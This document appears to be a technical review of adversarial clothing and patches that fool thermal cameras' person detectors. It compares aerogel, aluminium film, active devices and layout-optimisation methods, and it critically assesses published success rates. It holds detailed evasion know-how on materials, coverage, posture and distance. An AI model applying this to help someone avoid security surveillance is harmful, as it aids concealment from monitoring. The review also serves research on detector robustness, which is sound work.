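A 6 mm aerogel patch under thin cloth creates about 6°C of contrast through heat flow alone, even if the cloth transmits no radiation. In 20°C air, the outside of the cloth is about 22.9°C over the patch and 29.0°C where there is no patch. If the cloth let through 2% of the radiation from behind it, the contrast would rise by less than 0.2°C. A very thin synthetic coat might transmit more, but even 10% would add only about 0.9°C.

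If the coat hangs loose, the gap would make no difference if the camera saw through the cloth, but it would weaken a pattern that travels by heat flow. A centimetre of trapped air evens out the temperature of the cloth, and by the same calculation the contrast falls from 6°C to about 2.5°C. Heat also spreads sideways in the gap and blurs the pattern's edges. The pattern therefore depends on the coat's fit and on anything worn over it, and a thick jumper would erase most of it.

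### Aluminium film

The car stickers are aluminium film 0.08 mm thick. A later garment uses film 0.1 mm thick (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*). The sticker film is one seventy-fifth as thick as the aerogel and weighs about a fifth as much for the same area. It also needs no time to settle, because the emissivity changes as soon as the film is applied.

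Zhu and colleagues give handbook-style emissivities of about 0.1 for the film and 0.8 for the car, but report no measurement of the actual film on the actual paint. The error is probably small for clean film, but scratches, grease and dust raise the emissivity. A clear protective coat would prevent scratches, but most clear plastics absorb long-wave radiation, so anything more than a very thin layer would also raise the emissivity.

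Film is also shiny. This may not matter on a car at night, but it is conspicuous on a person in daylight and interferes with a pattern meant to fool an ordinary camera at the same time. To work around this, Zhu and colleagues divide the cloth of the 2026 visible-and-thermal garment into squares 25 mm wide, each carrying either printed colour or film. Where the program chooses film, they fix the visible colour to that of aluminium, so the dark squares in the thermal pattern cannot carry any of the printed pattern.

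The small squares also limit the range at which a camera can resolve the pattern. With the 640-pixel camera and 13 mm lens used to take the common FLIR training images, a 25 mm square is just under two pixels wide at 10 metres and about half a pixel wide at 40 metres.

Reflections cause more trouble on clothing than on a car. Film on the side of a sleeve that faces the wearer's chest reflects the chest's heat, so it looks warm until the wearer lifts the arm.

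### Transparent low-emissivity film

Window films use a metal layer far thinner than the car stickers, which still reflects long-wave radiation well but lets through much of the visible light. Kim and colleagues laid two of these films over a printed pattern, hoping to fool both visible and thermal cameras with one piece of cloth. One film has an emissivity of 0.06 and transmits 70% of visible light, and the other has an emissivity of 0.4 and transmits 69%. Both have metal layers on a polyester base.

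Bare fabric and the two films give three thermal shades. If the whole garment is at 30°C and the room at 20°C, the fabric would look like about 29.5°C, the weaker film 24.1°C and the stronger one 20.6°C, which is enough spacing for a three-level pattern. In a room at 27°C, the full range shrinks from about 9°C to less than 3°C, and the middle shade becomes hard to tell from the other two.

An earlier design from the same group had put the thermal patch (aluminium, steel and sandpaper) beside the printed one, which doubled the total size. The transparent films avoid this, but at 70% transmission only about half the light (0.7 × 0.7) returns, because it passes through the film once to reach the print and again on the way back. The metal also adds a tint. Kim and colleagues account for the tint by blending the film's colour into the print in their simulation. In one example they give the film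 a weight of 0.75, so the print contributes only a quarter of the final colour. Zhu and colleagues object to the films for these reasons and because they cost more than plain aluminium.

Neither design is clearly better. Transparent film weakens the print wherever it lies, while aluminium removes the print from the squares it covers and leaves the rest at full strength. A fair comparison would test both on the same cut of garment with the same pair of cameras.

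### What active devices add, and what they cost

Unlike fixed patches, active devices can, for example, make a surface warmer than the body or change the pattern after a failure. The table gives their main properties.

| Device | Control | Power or duration | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulbs (2021) | Heating only, about 10.6°C at the centre of each spot | Up to 22 W | Blurred spots on a 35 cm board |
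| Warming and cooling packs | One warm level and one cold | No electricity, but they fade | Separate blocks |
| Thermoelectric *AdvDisplay* (2025) | Any temperature from 20 to 50°C | 196 W | 81 units, each 4 cm wide |
| Electrochromic *AdvDyn* (2026) | Emissivity change of 0.32, apparent difference of 2 to 3°C | Switches at ±2.5 V | 24 cells |

For the bulb board, Zhu and colleagues also considered diodes and resistors, but chose bulbs because brightness gives a visible clue to temperature. They measured the temperature across one bulb's spot and found that a bell-shaped curve fitted it closely. With this curve, the program could model what each bulb would really contribute and only had to choose where the bulbs should go. The spots have no sharp edges, though, and a glowing board is easy to notice. The same approach later led to clothing with flexible carbon-fibre heaters, described in *Hiding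 from infrared detectors in real world with adversarial clothes* (2023).

Packs are simpler, but *AdvDisplay* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that they offer only two levels and can't hold their temperature for long. Unlike aerogel, a cooling pack can be colder than the air, so it would keep working for a while on a hot day, when insulation provides almost no contrast.

*AdvDisplay* has the finest control of the four. It consists of thermoelectric coolers, which pump heat from one face to the other and switch direction when the current reverses. A sensor and a feedback circuit hold each unit at its set temperature. Li and colleagues took 1,000 pictures while warming a unit from 20 to 50°C and fitted a curve relating temperature to brightness, with a typical error of about 3% of the brightness range. Few of the passive designs have a comparable calibration.

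Heat leaks between neighbouring units, so Li and colleagues insulated them from each other. They also biased the program towards patterns with small temperature steps and temperatures near that of the air. The changes to the program cut the leakage by almost half and the power from 254 to 196 watts, but the success rate in digital tests fell from 59.6% to 48.2%. At 196 watts, the device would drain a large laptop battery of 100 watt-hours in about half an hour. All of that power becomes heat, about twice what a resting adult gives off, and the device has to release it out of the camera's view.

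*AdvDyn* avoids the leakage by switching emissivity. Its 2 to 3°C of contrast fits the contrast equation if the surface was 6 to 9°C warmer than its surroundings, which is plausible for clothing in mild weather. Plain aluminium film next to fabric would give about 5 to 8°C in the same conditions, so the switchable array produces less than half the contrast. In trials with people, the array also did worse than foil-and-tape versions of the scene-specific patterns. Chen and colleagues call the transfer from computer to device "lossless", but in their own digital tests, going from a grid of 48 cells to the hardware's 24 lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points.

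### From a bench reading to a missed detection

A bench test can establish how much contrast a material gives and how long it lasts. Others can use the result only if it includes the temperatures of the body underneath, the air and the surroundings. "Aerogel insulates best" includes none of these. The 2 to 3°C figure for *AdvDyn* is more useful, but it omits the surrounding temperatures, so readers have to infer them to interpret it.

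Contrast with the background affects how well a patch works against a detector, at least up to a point. In a digital test, Chen and colleagues varied the shade of a patch from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The success rate was 82% for black and 60% for white, but only 35% at 0.6, close to the background shade of about 0.7. A bench test that finds almost no contrast is therefore good evidence that a pattern will fail.

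A strong reading is much weaker evidence that the material will succeed. The camera's automatic scaling can shrink the contrast before the detector receives the picture, and the arrangement of the material also matters. Temperature readings would not have distinguished the computed garments from the random ones in the 2022 trial, yet the computed one lowered the detector's average precision more than twice as much. Losing contrast does not always reduce the success rate much, either. When Zhu and colleagues left the car engines off for an hour, they suspected that the sticker pattern had become less clear, but the success rate fell only from 91% to 88%.

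## What digital experiments show about shape, position and coverage

The choice of material largely fixes its grey value in the thermal image, so the designer then has to decide where to put it. Research groups have used digital experiments to compare far more arrangements than anyone could sew. The results leave little doubt that arrangement matters as well as quantity, but they are weaker evidence about which arrangement is best, because a low success rate can come from a bad search as well as a bad design.

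### The mask

Let x be a thermal image, x̂ an image of the same size filled with the material's grey value, and M a mask that is 1 where the material covers the target and 0 everywhere else. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, write the patterned image as

x_adv = x(1 − M) + x̂M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. If a shirt has grey value 0.8 and the material 0.2, a covered pixel becomes 0.2 and an uncovered one stays at 0.8. Wei and colleagues took x̂ from a thermal photograph of aerogel on a person, where the covered area had almost the same grey value throughout. With x̂ fixed, a program can change only M, and it looks for the mask that gives the detector's score its lowest value.

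A grid of 20 by 20 cells allows 2⁴⁰⁰ masks, or about 10¹²⁰, which is too many to try. The usual method of making repeated small changes doesn't apply directly, because each cell is either covered or bare. A mask value of 0.5 would set the shirt pixel to 0.5, a shade the material can't provide. The program therefore has to allow intermediate values during the search and remove them by the end. An unrestricted search also tends to scatter covered pixels all over the body, so the program has to avoid masks that nobody could cut out.

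### Keeping the mask makeable

For the 2022 "QR code" clothing, Zhu and colleagues gave each cell a probability of being covered. They used Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise and pushes each value close to 0 or 1 while still letting the program calculate the effect of small changes. At the end, they rounded each cell to covered or bare. The pattern repeats across the cloth because a tailor may cut it anywhere. During optimisation, the program cropped random pieces from the repeated pattern so that the design would work wherever the cloth was cut.

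Wei and colleagues wanted one solid patch instead. Their method, which later papers call AIP, starts from random values at every pixel inside the person's outline and adds two terms to the detector's score. One penalises the covered area and pushes high values towards 1. The other rewards clustering by scoring a covered pixel higher the more of its eight neighbours are covered, with zero for an isolated pixel. The program stops as soon as the top score falls below the detection threshold and the patch is small enough, which leaves little margin if an operator later lowers the threshold.

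A patch can also be one piece from the start. Yong and colleagues describe its outline as a Fourier series,

F(t) = Σ cₖ e^(ikt), with k running from −K to K

As t goes from 0 to 2π, the point F(t) travels once round the outline. The coefficient c₀ sets the centre of the patch, c₁ and c₋₁ give it the shape of an ellipse, and higher terms add lobes and dents. With K = 6, 13 complex coefficients, or 26 real numbers, define the outline. To turn the outline into a mask, the program calculates how many times the curve winds round each pixel, which is once for pixels inside a simple outline and zero for pixels outside. Extra terms in the optimisation objective keep the area small and the edge smooth. The curve is always closed, but it can cross itself like a figure eight, giving two lobes that meet only at a point and are inconvenient to make from one piece of material.

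*AdvDyn* uses a coarse grid of 8 by 6 cells. Chen and colleagues produce it by averaging blocks of a finer random image, then use Gumbel-softmax to force each cell to one of two levels. They aim to make the detector's internal features for the person resemble those of the background, rather than lowering the detector's score directly. The text describes the symbol S as similarity, but if that is right, the printed formulas would reward the opposite of this aim, so anyone repeating the work would first have to work out the correct sign.

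In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu and colleagues begin with a 6 by 6 grid and let the edges of the cells bow in or out. They limit each bend to 45% of the cell spacing so that neighbouring edges can't collide. They search for patterns using particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the detector's scores, not its internals. The search keeps 50 candidate patterns and, for ten rounds, moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best pattern in the group.

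The 2026 clothing by Zhu and colleagues uses identical squares, which avoids the problem of cutting shapes. The program sets only each square's position and rotation, and a spacing term discourages overlaps. A renderer then wraps the layout around a 3D model of a person in a coat. The same group's car stickers use a related method on a car mesh.

| Design | What the program chooses | Images behind each pattern |
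|---|---|---|
| "QR code" clothing | 400 cells, covered or bare | A training set of people |
| AIP | Every pixel on the person | One image |
| Fourier outline | 26 numbers | One image |
| *AdvDyn* | 48 cells, dark or light | A training set of people |
| Curved blocks | 36 cells and the bends of their edges | All the people in one test |
| Clothing with squares | Position and angle of 36 squares | Many views and backgrounds |

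The meaning of a success rate depends on the last column. When a program computes a new mask for each image, a 90% rate means that it found a working pattern for 90% of the images, but a person can't cut a new patch for every frame of a video. A universal pattern, which is meant to work in many images, faces a harder test and is closer to what somebody could wear.

In 2022, Zhu and colleagues computed a single pattern for their "QR code" clothing from 7,873 training images and tested it on 2,027 others. Hu and colleagues are therefore wrong to list that clothing as specific to single instances and to call their own pattern the first universal one against infrared pedestrian detectors. They optimised each pattern over the same samples that they used for their main results, so their tests on other datasets are more informative. A pattern computed for YOLOv3 on one dataset had a success rate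 of 62% on that dataset and between 34% and 77% on four others.

### Random variation during the search

To allow for the random changes of size, angle and brightness described earlier, most of these programs minimise an average score,

L(M) = average over images i and random changes t of score(t(x_adv,i))

This technique is called expectation over transformation. For the 2022 clothing, Zhu and colleagues also warped the pattern to imitate creased cloth. Wei and colleagues' published algorithm has no such step, although their patches still worked in physical trials.

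In *AdvDyn*, Chen and colleagues add more noise when the background is cluttered and more blur when the person is far away. They also find the shoulders and hips in each picture and stretch the patch to fit between them, so its shape changes to match when the person turns or leans.

The amount of variation the program allows matters as much as the kind. For the 2026 clothing, Zhu and colleagues shifted the squares by up to half a centimetre and rotated them by less than two degrees, which is about the accuracy of careful sewing. They also varied the squares' brightness by up to a tenth of the full scale. Yong and colleagues varied the patch by up to 20 of the 256 shades. In a frame running from 10 to 35°C, those brightness ranges correspond to 2.5 and 2.0°C.

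An aerogel patch warms by about 0.75°C for each 1°C rise in air temperature, according to the heat balance given earlier. The random brightness changes therefore cover a difference of about 3°C in air temperature. If the air warmed from 20 to 32°C, the outer face of the patch would warm by 9°C and lose nearly all of its contrast. Averaging over small changes in brightness can't make a pattern robust to a change that large.

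### Shape and position

Wei and colleagues measured what it costs to turn scattered pixels into a usable patch. With only the detector's score to minimise, their program succeeded on every image, but the masks looked like noisy QR codes. Adding the terms for area and two-level values produced grainy dots and a success rate of 99.6%. The clustering term then pulled the dots together, raising the measure of clustering about elevenfold, and success fell to 93.6%. A loss of 6.4 percentage points is a small price for something that a person can cut out and attach. (In a later re-run by Yong and colleagues, the patches still came out in fragments.)

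Next they tested shape and position separately. Success averaged 59.7% when they kept each computed shape but moved it to five random places on the body, and 54.2% when they kept the computed position but substituted five ordinary shapes, such as a square, a triangle and a rhombus. Both choices clearly matter, and neither seems much more important than the other. The group also lists 0% for using neither the computed shape nor the computed position, but they describe no separate experiment for this case, so the figure may be the result without a patch. For real patches, 0% would be surprising, given how well random patterns do in other studies.

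A very simple shape can be enough, though. In *Adversarial Infrared Geometry*, Tiliwalidi, Hu and colleagues (2024) restricted their program to two lines, a triangle or an ellipse. Lines succeeded in 93.1% of digital tests, triangles in 86.8% and ellipses in all of them. The program needed an average of 72 tries for the lines and 113 for the triangle, but fewer than three for the ellipse, so nearly any ellipse must have worked. If almost anything defeats the detector, the experiment can't show that careful design helps. The group meant to use cold patches, which are not strictly passive, but this doesn't affect the digital tests because they only involve drawing a grey shape on an image.

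Yong and colleagues found more benefit from more complex outlines. Their outlines lowered the detector's confidence by an average of 0.32 with K = 3 and 0.72 with K = 6, but raising K to 10 added only another 0.06. Part of this levelling off comes from the stopping rule, since the program quits once the score has stayed below 0.1 for ten rounds, which leaves little for a more complex outline to gain.

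Some of these comparisons are less certain because the test sets are small. Hu and colleagues report a success rate of 62.4% for curved edges and 52.2% for straight ones. Most of their YOLOv3 results on the main dataset correspond to whole numbers out of 157 people, so this gap is 98 people against 82. The difference may well be real, but chance alone would move each rate by about four points up or down.

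A bigger problem is that their comparison of simple and flexible curves may mix results from two datasets. They report 62.4% for the simplest curves and 39 to 47% for four more flexible kinds, and conclude that extra freedom does harm. The lower percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of people out of 157, but they do out of 143, which also fits the YOLOv3 results on M3FD, a harder dataset. The simplest curves scored 35.7% on M3FD. If the group tested the flexible curves on M3FD too, those curves did better than the simple ones, and the conclusion should be reversed.

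### Coverage

In digital tests of the 2022 design, Zhu and colleagues found that the computed pattern lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 87.7%, a random pattern of cells by 57.9% and a plain black patch by 30.1%. The black patch hides the most heat, so hiding heat is not the only thing that matters. Breaking up the warm area at random helped, and computing the arrangement helped further.

The sides of these patches measured only 10% to 30% of the person's height, and the program put them at random places on the body. The black patch is therefore a poor stand-in for a fully insulated garment, although the group describes it as one. Yong and colleagues also note that earlier papers often calculate AP from high-scoring boxes only, which can exaggerate the drop. If that applies here, all three numbers are less impressive than they look, though their order may not change.

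Zhu and colleagues then raised the program's penalty for each covered cell. The covered share fell from 52.0% to 44.3%, and the drop in AP shrank only from 89.2% to 87.2%. They describe this as a trade-off between material and effect, but it is very mild. Adding coverage also can't keep increasing the effect all the way to 100%, because the plain black patch covers its whole area and does far worse.

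The results for the 2026 clothing are clearer because Zhu and colleagues varied the number and size of the squares separately. The table also lists the total area of material, calculated from their figures.

| Squares | Side | Total area | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 cm | 0.02 m² | 22.4% |
| 36 | 2 cm | 0.01 m² | 51.3% |
| 24 | 6 cm | 0.09 m² | 72.2% |
| 36 | 6 cm | 0.13 m² | 86.4% |
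| 60 | 6 cm | 0.22 m² | 83.7% |
| 36 | 12 cm | 0.52 m² | 78.1% |

Thirty-six small squares did more than twice as well as six larger ones, with less material. This is probably partly because the simulated camera moved all the way round the person. With six squares, only one or two are visible in most views of the coat, while with 36, some are visible from every side. The camera was also only 2.5 to 5 metres away. At 40 metres, a 2 cm square would be less than half a pixel wide on the camera that took the training images, and the advantage of small squares would probably disappear.

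Attack success peaked at 36 squares and fell by 2.7 points at 60. Zhu and colleagues connect this drop with the weak effect of fully insulated clothing, and the larger fall with 12 cm squares is consistent with that explanation. The drop could also be chance variation, since it is small and they report no repeated runs, or it could arise because 60 squares are harder to arrange well, especially with a spacing term that pushes them apart.

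Comparing a computed layout with random ones is the best way to test whether the arrangement adds to the material's effect. Thirty-six randomly placed squares had a success rate of 38.2%, against 86.4% for the computed layout and 4.7% for an ordinary coat. The gap was about the same on two other datasets. In Chen and colleagues' tests, randomly placed patches succeeded 5.4% of the time, against 81.2% for *AdvDyn*. The random results differ this much because the studies use different detectors, measures and amounts of material, so a random result from one study can't serve as a baseline for another.

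Hu and colleagues report a smaller advantage, 62.4% for particle swarm optimisation against 55.4% for random search. Random search is a much stronger baseline than a random pattern, because it tries many patterns and keeps the best. The difference is 11 people out of 157, which suggests that choosing the best of a few hundred bent-edge patterns gets most of the benefit.

Bigger patches generally work better until they become too solid. When Chen and colleagues increased the relative size of the patch from 0.18 to 0.28, the attack's success rate rose from 46.8% to 89.4%. A plain black patch of the same size scored 41 percentage points lower than their pattern. Yong and colleagues also found that larger outlines worked better, although their default patches covered only 11.7% of the person's bounding box on average.

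### Why finer grids did worse

A finer grid allows more patterns but often lowered the success rate. Chen and colleagues got 74.9% with 8 by 6 cells and about 18 points less with 11 by 9. The coarser 6 by 4 grid of their switchable device also did worse, as noted in the bench section. In the 2022 study by Zhu and colleagues, AP fell by 64.9% with a 10 by 10 pattern, 87.7% with 20 by 20 and 83.6% with 40 by 40.

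A 40 by 40 grid can reproduce any 20 by 20 pattern exactly, either by treating each group of four cells as one or by repeating the smaller pattern four times, so the best 40 by 40 pattern can't do worse than the best 20 by 20 pattern on the images used to compute it. If it scores lower in the test, either the program failed to find it or it fitted those images too closely. The lower score therefore doesn't show that detectors are most vulnerable to blocks of a certain size. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute their finest grid's poor result to local optima, which are patterns that no small change improves even though a much better one exists.

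The spacing term in the 2026 clothing supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues added it to make the coat easier to produce, but it also raised success from 72.7% to 86.4%. Every layout that satisfies the term was already available without it, so it must have helped by steering the search away from bad layouts. When they made the term ten times stronger, success fell to 76.6%.

The lower success rate of the coarsest designs more likely comes from a lack of good patterns than from a failure to find them. A grid of 6 by 4 cells allows about 17 million patterns, few enough that a fast computer could try every one on a single image within hours. Better software might improve the finer grids, although a distant camera would still blur their details.

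### Grey level

Most digital tests draw the patch as pure black, the shade that most favours the attack. In the *AdvDyn* test described earlier, a grey close to the background did less than half as well as black. Chen and colleagues conclude that contrast is essential.

Hu and colleagues found a much weaker effect. Their success rate was 62.4% with black, 53.5% with a fairly dark grey, 59.9% with a light grey and 51.6% with white. They take this as support for cold patches, but black's 11-point advantage over white is modest for a design that is supposed to work because it is cold. A pattern in almost any shade seems to have disturbed the detector about half the time.

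Recomputing the pattern for the patch's actual shade may help. When Yong and colleagues did this, the attack succeeded steadily less often as the patch became lighter, but it still worked fairly often at a grey value of 0.8. A designer who knows a material will look grey could therefore give the program that grey value instead of black, as Wei and colleagues did with the aerogel they measured.

This matters because real aerogel often looks grey in thermal images. If a camera scales its picture from 10 to 35°C, the earlier patch at 23.3°C on fabric at 29.0°C gives grey values of 0.53 and 0.76. The patch would be black only if it were the coldest thing in the frame, and outdoors a strip of cold sky is enough to make it grey.

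### What digital tests leave out

The mask equation leaves every uncovered pixel unchanged, so it omits the shift in shades that automatic scaling causes when a very cold patch enters the frame. Adding random brightness only approximates this shift. A more accurate simulation would have to insert the patch into the raw temperature data and then apply the camera's own scaling.

The equation also gives every covered pixel the same grey value, which is reasonable for flat aerogel indoors but much less so for creased film. Three-dimensional models show how a layout bends round the body and which squares are out of sight, but they don't calculate how the material exchanges heat with the coat. In the 2026 clothing model, Zhu and colleagues used photographs of real fabric but still added the aerogel as plain dark squares.

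The choice of test images can make the task easier or harder. Wei and colleagues used people whom the detector found with high confidence, and Yong and colleagues selected about 120 of the most confident detections. Both choices avoid counting people the detector would have missed anyway as successes for the pattern. Hu and colleagues removed everyone less than 120 pixels tall. With the camera that took their main dataset, a person 1.75 metres tall appears 120 pixels tall at about 11 metres, so these tests provide almost no information about distant people.

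Digital results also tend to overstate the effect of weak designs. In the 2022 study, the computed pattern kept about three quarters of its effect on AP when moved from images to real clothing, and the random pattern kept half. The comparison is rough because the images and garments differed in size and coverage, but a pattern that does moderately well in digital tests may do very little on a person.

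## Trials with people in front of ground cameras

When a person wears a pattern, it can crease, warm up or be hidden behind an arm, which digital tests do not capture. Since 2022, research groups have filmed people wearing passive or nearly passive patterns in at least seven trials. Most of the headline success rates lie between 60% and 95%, but the set-ups differ too much for a meaningful ranking of the designs by these rates.

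| Trial | People | Distance | Images | Detector and threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerogel clothing, 2022 | 5 | 3, 5 and 7 m | 3,600 | YOLOv3, AP | Ordinary, fully insulated and random clothing |
| AIP aerogel patch, 2023 | Not given | 4 and 6 m | About 200 per condition | YOLOv3, 0.5 | No patch |
| Aerogel coat, 2026 | 8 | 3, 5 and 7 m | 6,000 | YOLOv9, 0.7 | Ordinary and random coats |
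| Fabric-and-foil garment, 2026 | 5 | 2 to 15 m | 5,220 | YOLOv11, 0.6 | Ordinary and random garments, an earlier patch |
| Fourier patch, 2026 | Not given | 15 to 45 m | Not given | YOLOv3, 0.1 to 0.7 | No patch |
| *AdvDyn* foil patterns, 2026 | Not given | 2 to 8 m | 2,400 indoors | YOLOv5, 0.3 | No patch |
| Cold packs, 2026 | Not given | 4.8 to 8.4 m | 232 | YOLOv3, 0.5 | Nothing |

### What the arrangement adds on a real body

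Only three of these trials included a garment that used the same material as the computed pattern but arranged it randomly. In 2022, Zhu and colleagues recorded 120 videos of volunteers turning on the spot, half indoors and half outdoors. That total would fit five people each making one ten-second turn in each of four garments, at three distances, both indoors and outdoors. The same people wore every garment in the same places, so differences between people can't explain why the computed pattern lowered the detector's AP by 64.6% and the random one by only 28.3%. The 3,600 frames overstate the sample size because frames a third of a second apart are nearly identical, so 30 turns per garment is a fairer count.

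Zhu and colleagues tested the 2026 coat using the same trial design, with eight volunteers and a newer detector. The detector missed people wearing the computed coat in 80.1% of images indoors and 76.9% outdoors. The miss rates were 26.5% and 23.0% with randomly placed squares, and 7.1% and 8.4% with ordinary coats. Indoors, the aerogel itself added about 19 percentage points to the miss rate, and the computed arrangement added another 54. This is the best evidence that the arrangement matters on real people, because both patterned coats carried the same 36 squares.

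The contrast was even sharper for the fabric-and-foil garment. Zhu and colleagues filmed five volunteers in groups of two to four, from all sides and from morning to nightfall, with a phone and a thermal camera at the same time. The thermal detector missed people wearing the garment with computed foil placement in 64.4% of images. When the foil was placed at random, it missed them in 9.7%, about as often as when they wore ordinary clothes (11.6%).

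That garment also had the largest drop from its digital success rate, which was 99.4%. This is probably because the computer model gives all the film one fixed thermal shade, whereas some of the real film would have reflected the other warm people in the group. The ordinary phone pictures matter too, because a guard post with both thermal and visible-light cameras could raise the alarm if either detector found someone. The visible-light detector missed the wearer in 61.2% of images, so both detectors must have missed the wearer in 26% to 61% of image pairs.

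The other four trials don't separate the effect of the pattern from that of the material. This matters most for the cold packs, which Hu and colleagues placed inside a transparent raincoat. They report an overall success rate of 92.6% against YOLOv3, compared with only 62.4% in their digital tests against the same detector. (The rates they list by distance average about 95%, not 92.6%.) The raincoat, the short distances or the coldness of the packs may explain some of the higher physical rate. Filming the raincoat alone, and then with the packs shuffled, would have shown how much the pattern contributed.

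### Against other detectors

Each group measured these rates on the detector for which it computed its pattern. When Zhu and colleagues ran the images of the YOLOv9 coat through other detectors, the success rate was 50% against YOLOv8, 42% against YOLOv11 and 19% against DINO, a transformer-based detector. They report no results for a random coat on these detectors. Random squares had success rates of 23% to 27% against YOLOv9, so the 19% for DINO might be due to the material alone.

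They then made a second coat from a pattern computed against three detectors together, and it reached 68%, 63% and 57% against the same three unseen detectors. This large improvement makes the coat a more serious problem for someone running a camera whose software the wearer doesn't know. The 2022 clothing had gained less from the same approach. The version that Zhu and colleagues computed against four detectors lowered the AP of Libra R-CNN by 51.9% and RetinaNet by 40.4%, but that of Deformable DETR, another transformer, by only 16.2%. Part of the difference is probably because all four detectors used to compute that version were convolutional networks, whereas the three used for the 2026 coat included a transformer.

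### Angle and posture

A single patch on the chest works only against cameras that can see the chest. Wei and colleagues filmed their aerogel patch for about 20 seconds in each condition, starting with a person indoors, facing the camera from 4 metres away. The success rate was 94.7% from the front, 92.0% at 10 degrees, 89.1% at 20 degrees and 83.4% at 30 degrees. A flat patch looks only 13% narrower at 30 degrees than from the front, so the loss is still mild. At 60 degrees it would look half as wide, and from the side nearly vanish. Wei and colleagues suggest putting at least six patches around the body to cover every direction, but they didn't test this.

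The fabric-and-foil trial gives an idea of how much less effective a one-sided patch is when the camera can be anywhere. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues had volunteers hold the aerogel patch from *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), which was meant to fool visible and thermal detectors together. When the volunteers were filmed from all sides, the thermal detector missed them in 22.2% of images, about twice the rate for ordinary clothes. The comparison is a bit unfair because the patch's designers never meant it to work from behind.

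Clothing does much better here. At 5 metres, the 2026 coat succeeded more than 77% of the time from every direction Zhu and colleagues tested. Like the 2022 clothing, it worked best from the front and back and worst from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. Chen and colleagues computed a foil pattern for the upper body, stretching it to fit turned bodies as they did so. It succeeded 91.6% of the time at 45 degrees, the widest angle they tested.

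A change in posture can weaken the camouflage as much as a change in viewing angle. The AIP patch fell from 94.7% to 76.7% when the person sat down. Zhu and colleagues varied sitting and arm position separately for the 2026 coat, with six videos of about ten seconds for each combination.

| Arms | Standing | Sitting |
|---|---|---|
| Hanging | 81.1% | 77.5% |
| Lifted | 76.9% | 75.3% |
| Spread | 73.2% | 72.0% |
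| Crossed | 60.8% | 56.2% |

Sitting made little difference to the coat's effectiveness. Crossing the arms reduced it by about 20 points, whether the wearer sat or stood, because the forearms cover squares on the chest. The group's computer model stands with its arms hanging, so the program never handled a covered chest. A rucksack worn on the front or a child in a sling would presumably reduce effectiveness by at least as much.

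### Distance

Most of these designs become less effective as the wearer moves away from the camera. The AIP patch's success rate dropped from 94.7% at 4 metres to 77.3% at 6 metres. The cold packs succeeded every time up to 6 metres and 85.3% of the time at 8.4 metres. The 2022 clothing stayed above 80% between 3 and 7 metres and then fell faster, and the 2026 coat stayed above 78% until 8 metres before dropping quickly.

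The groups mostly blame the pattern blurring as the person covers fewer pixels. This is plausible for the 2022 clothing. In its digital tests, each cell of the pattern was about 1% of the person's height, or just under 2 cm. At 7 metres, one pixel from the camera that took the training images covers 0.9 cm, and YOLOv3 then shrinks the image from 640 pixels wide to 416. Each cell would end up little more than a pixel wide.

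Loss of detail with distance is a poor explanation for the 2026 coat's limited range. The coat's squares are 6 cm wide, so a camera should be able to resolve them more than three times as far away as 2 cm cells, yet the useful range grew only from about 7 to 8 metres. On the training camera, a 6 cm square would still be nearly six pixels wide at 8 metres. A better explanation may be that the program only simulated distances from 2.5 to 5 metres, so it never had to find an arrangement that works when the person appears smaller in the image. If so, simulating longer distances could extend the coat's range without changing the material.

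The Fourier patch, by contrast, works better from far away. Yong and colleagues cut it from fibreglass insulation faced with aluminium foil. They filmed one person carrying it while walking towards the camera, from 45 metres away to 15 metres.

| Distance | Success at threshold 0.1 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 45 m | 10% | 92% | 100% |
| 25 to 35 m | 11% | 60% | 88% |
| 15 to 25 m | 4% | 16% | 31% |

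Yong and colleagues explain that the detector picks up stronger details of the person at close range. The patch is large enough to show up at longer range. In its default setting, it can span up to 60% of the person's height, about a metre on an adult, which is still around 20 pixels at 40 metres on the training camera described earlier. At that distance the person is a blur, and the patch hides much of the warm torso. At 15 metres the camera also resolves the head, arms and legs, which the patch doesn't cover. A small square has the opposite problem, because from far away it merges with the cloth around it.

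The patch's apparent size may also matter. The program computed the patch on a single image and varied its size by only 10% either way, so the patch could work best when the person appears about as large as in that image. The trial can't separate this from the other explanation. Yong and colleagues say that the detector consistently found a person walking alongside without a patch, but they don't give that person's miss rate by distance. Some of the 100% miss rate at long range could therefore come from the ordinary difficulty of detecting someone 45 metres away.

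The camouflage's measured success depends heavily on the detector's score threshold. At 35 to 45 metres, the score fell below 0.3 in 92% of frames but below 0.1 in only 10%. In 82% of frames, therefore, the detector still drew a box around the person, with a score between 0.1 and 0.3. Lowering the threshold would recover most of those detections. It would also produce more false alarms, but software that follows a target from frame to frame might limit them, since a weak box that keeps moving at walking pace is unlikely to be noise.

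Yong and colleagues also ran separate tests at 20 metres, and the results don't fit the walking test well. At a threshold of 0.5, the success rate was 44% with a moving camera, 48% with a shaking one, 74% with a moving person, 98% after a change of clothes and 100% with the patch on the back. At night, with the person standing still, it was 96%. In the walking test, the rate between 15 and 25 metres was 31%. If success rises with distance and the person walked at a steady pace, a rate of 74% at 20 metres implies at least 37% over the whole interval, and 98% implies at least 49%. Something besides distance must have changed between the tests, perhaps the clothing or how the person held the patch. The 31% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the person holding the patch evaded detection in every trial from 20 to 40 metres.

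Chen and colleagues' success rate fell less with distance, though they tested over a shorter range. Their foil patterns, with cells several centimetres wide, succeeded 98.2% of the time at 2 metres and 90.1% at 8 metres, at the fairly strict threshold of 0.3. Without a pattern, the detector found 98.7% of people over the same distances and angles, so hardly any of that success came from people it would have missed anyway.

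### Warm air and sunshine

The aerogel coat did slightly worse outdoors than indoors, and Zhu and colleagues suggest hot weather as one possible reason. They write that above about 30°C, the patches come close to body temperature and the pattern is no longer clear. This fits the earlier heat balance, which gives only 1.3°C of contrast in 30°C air.

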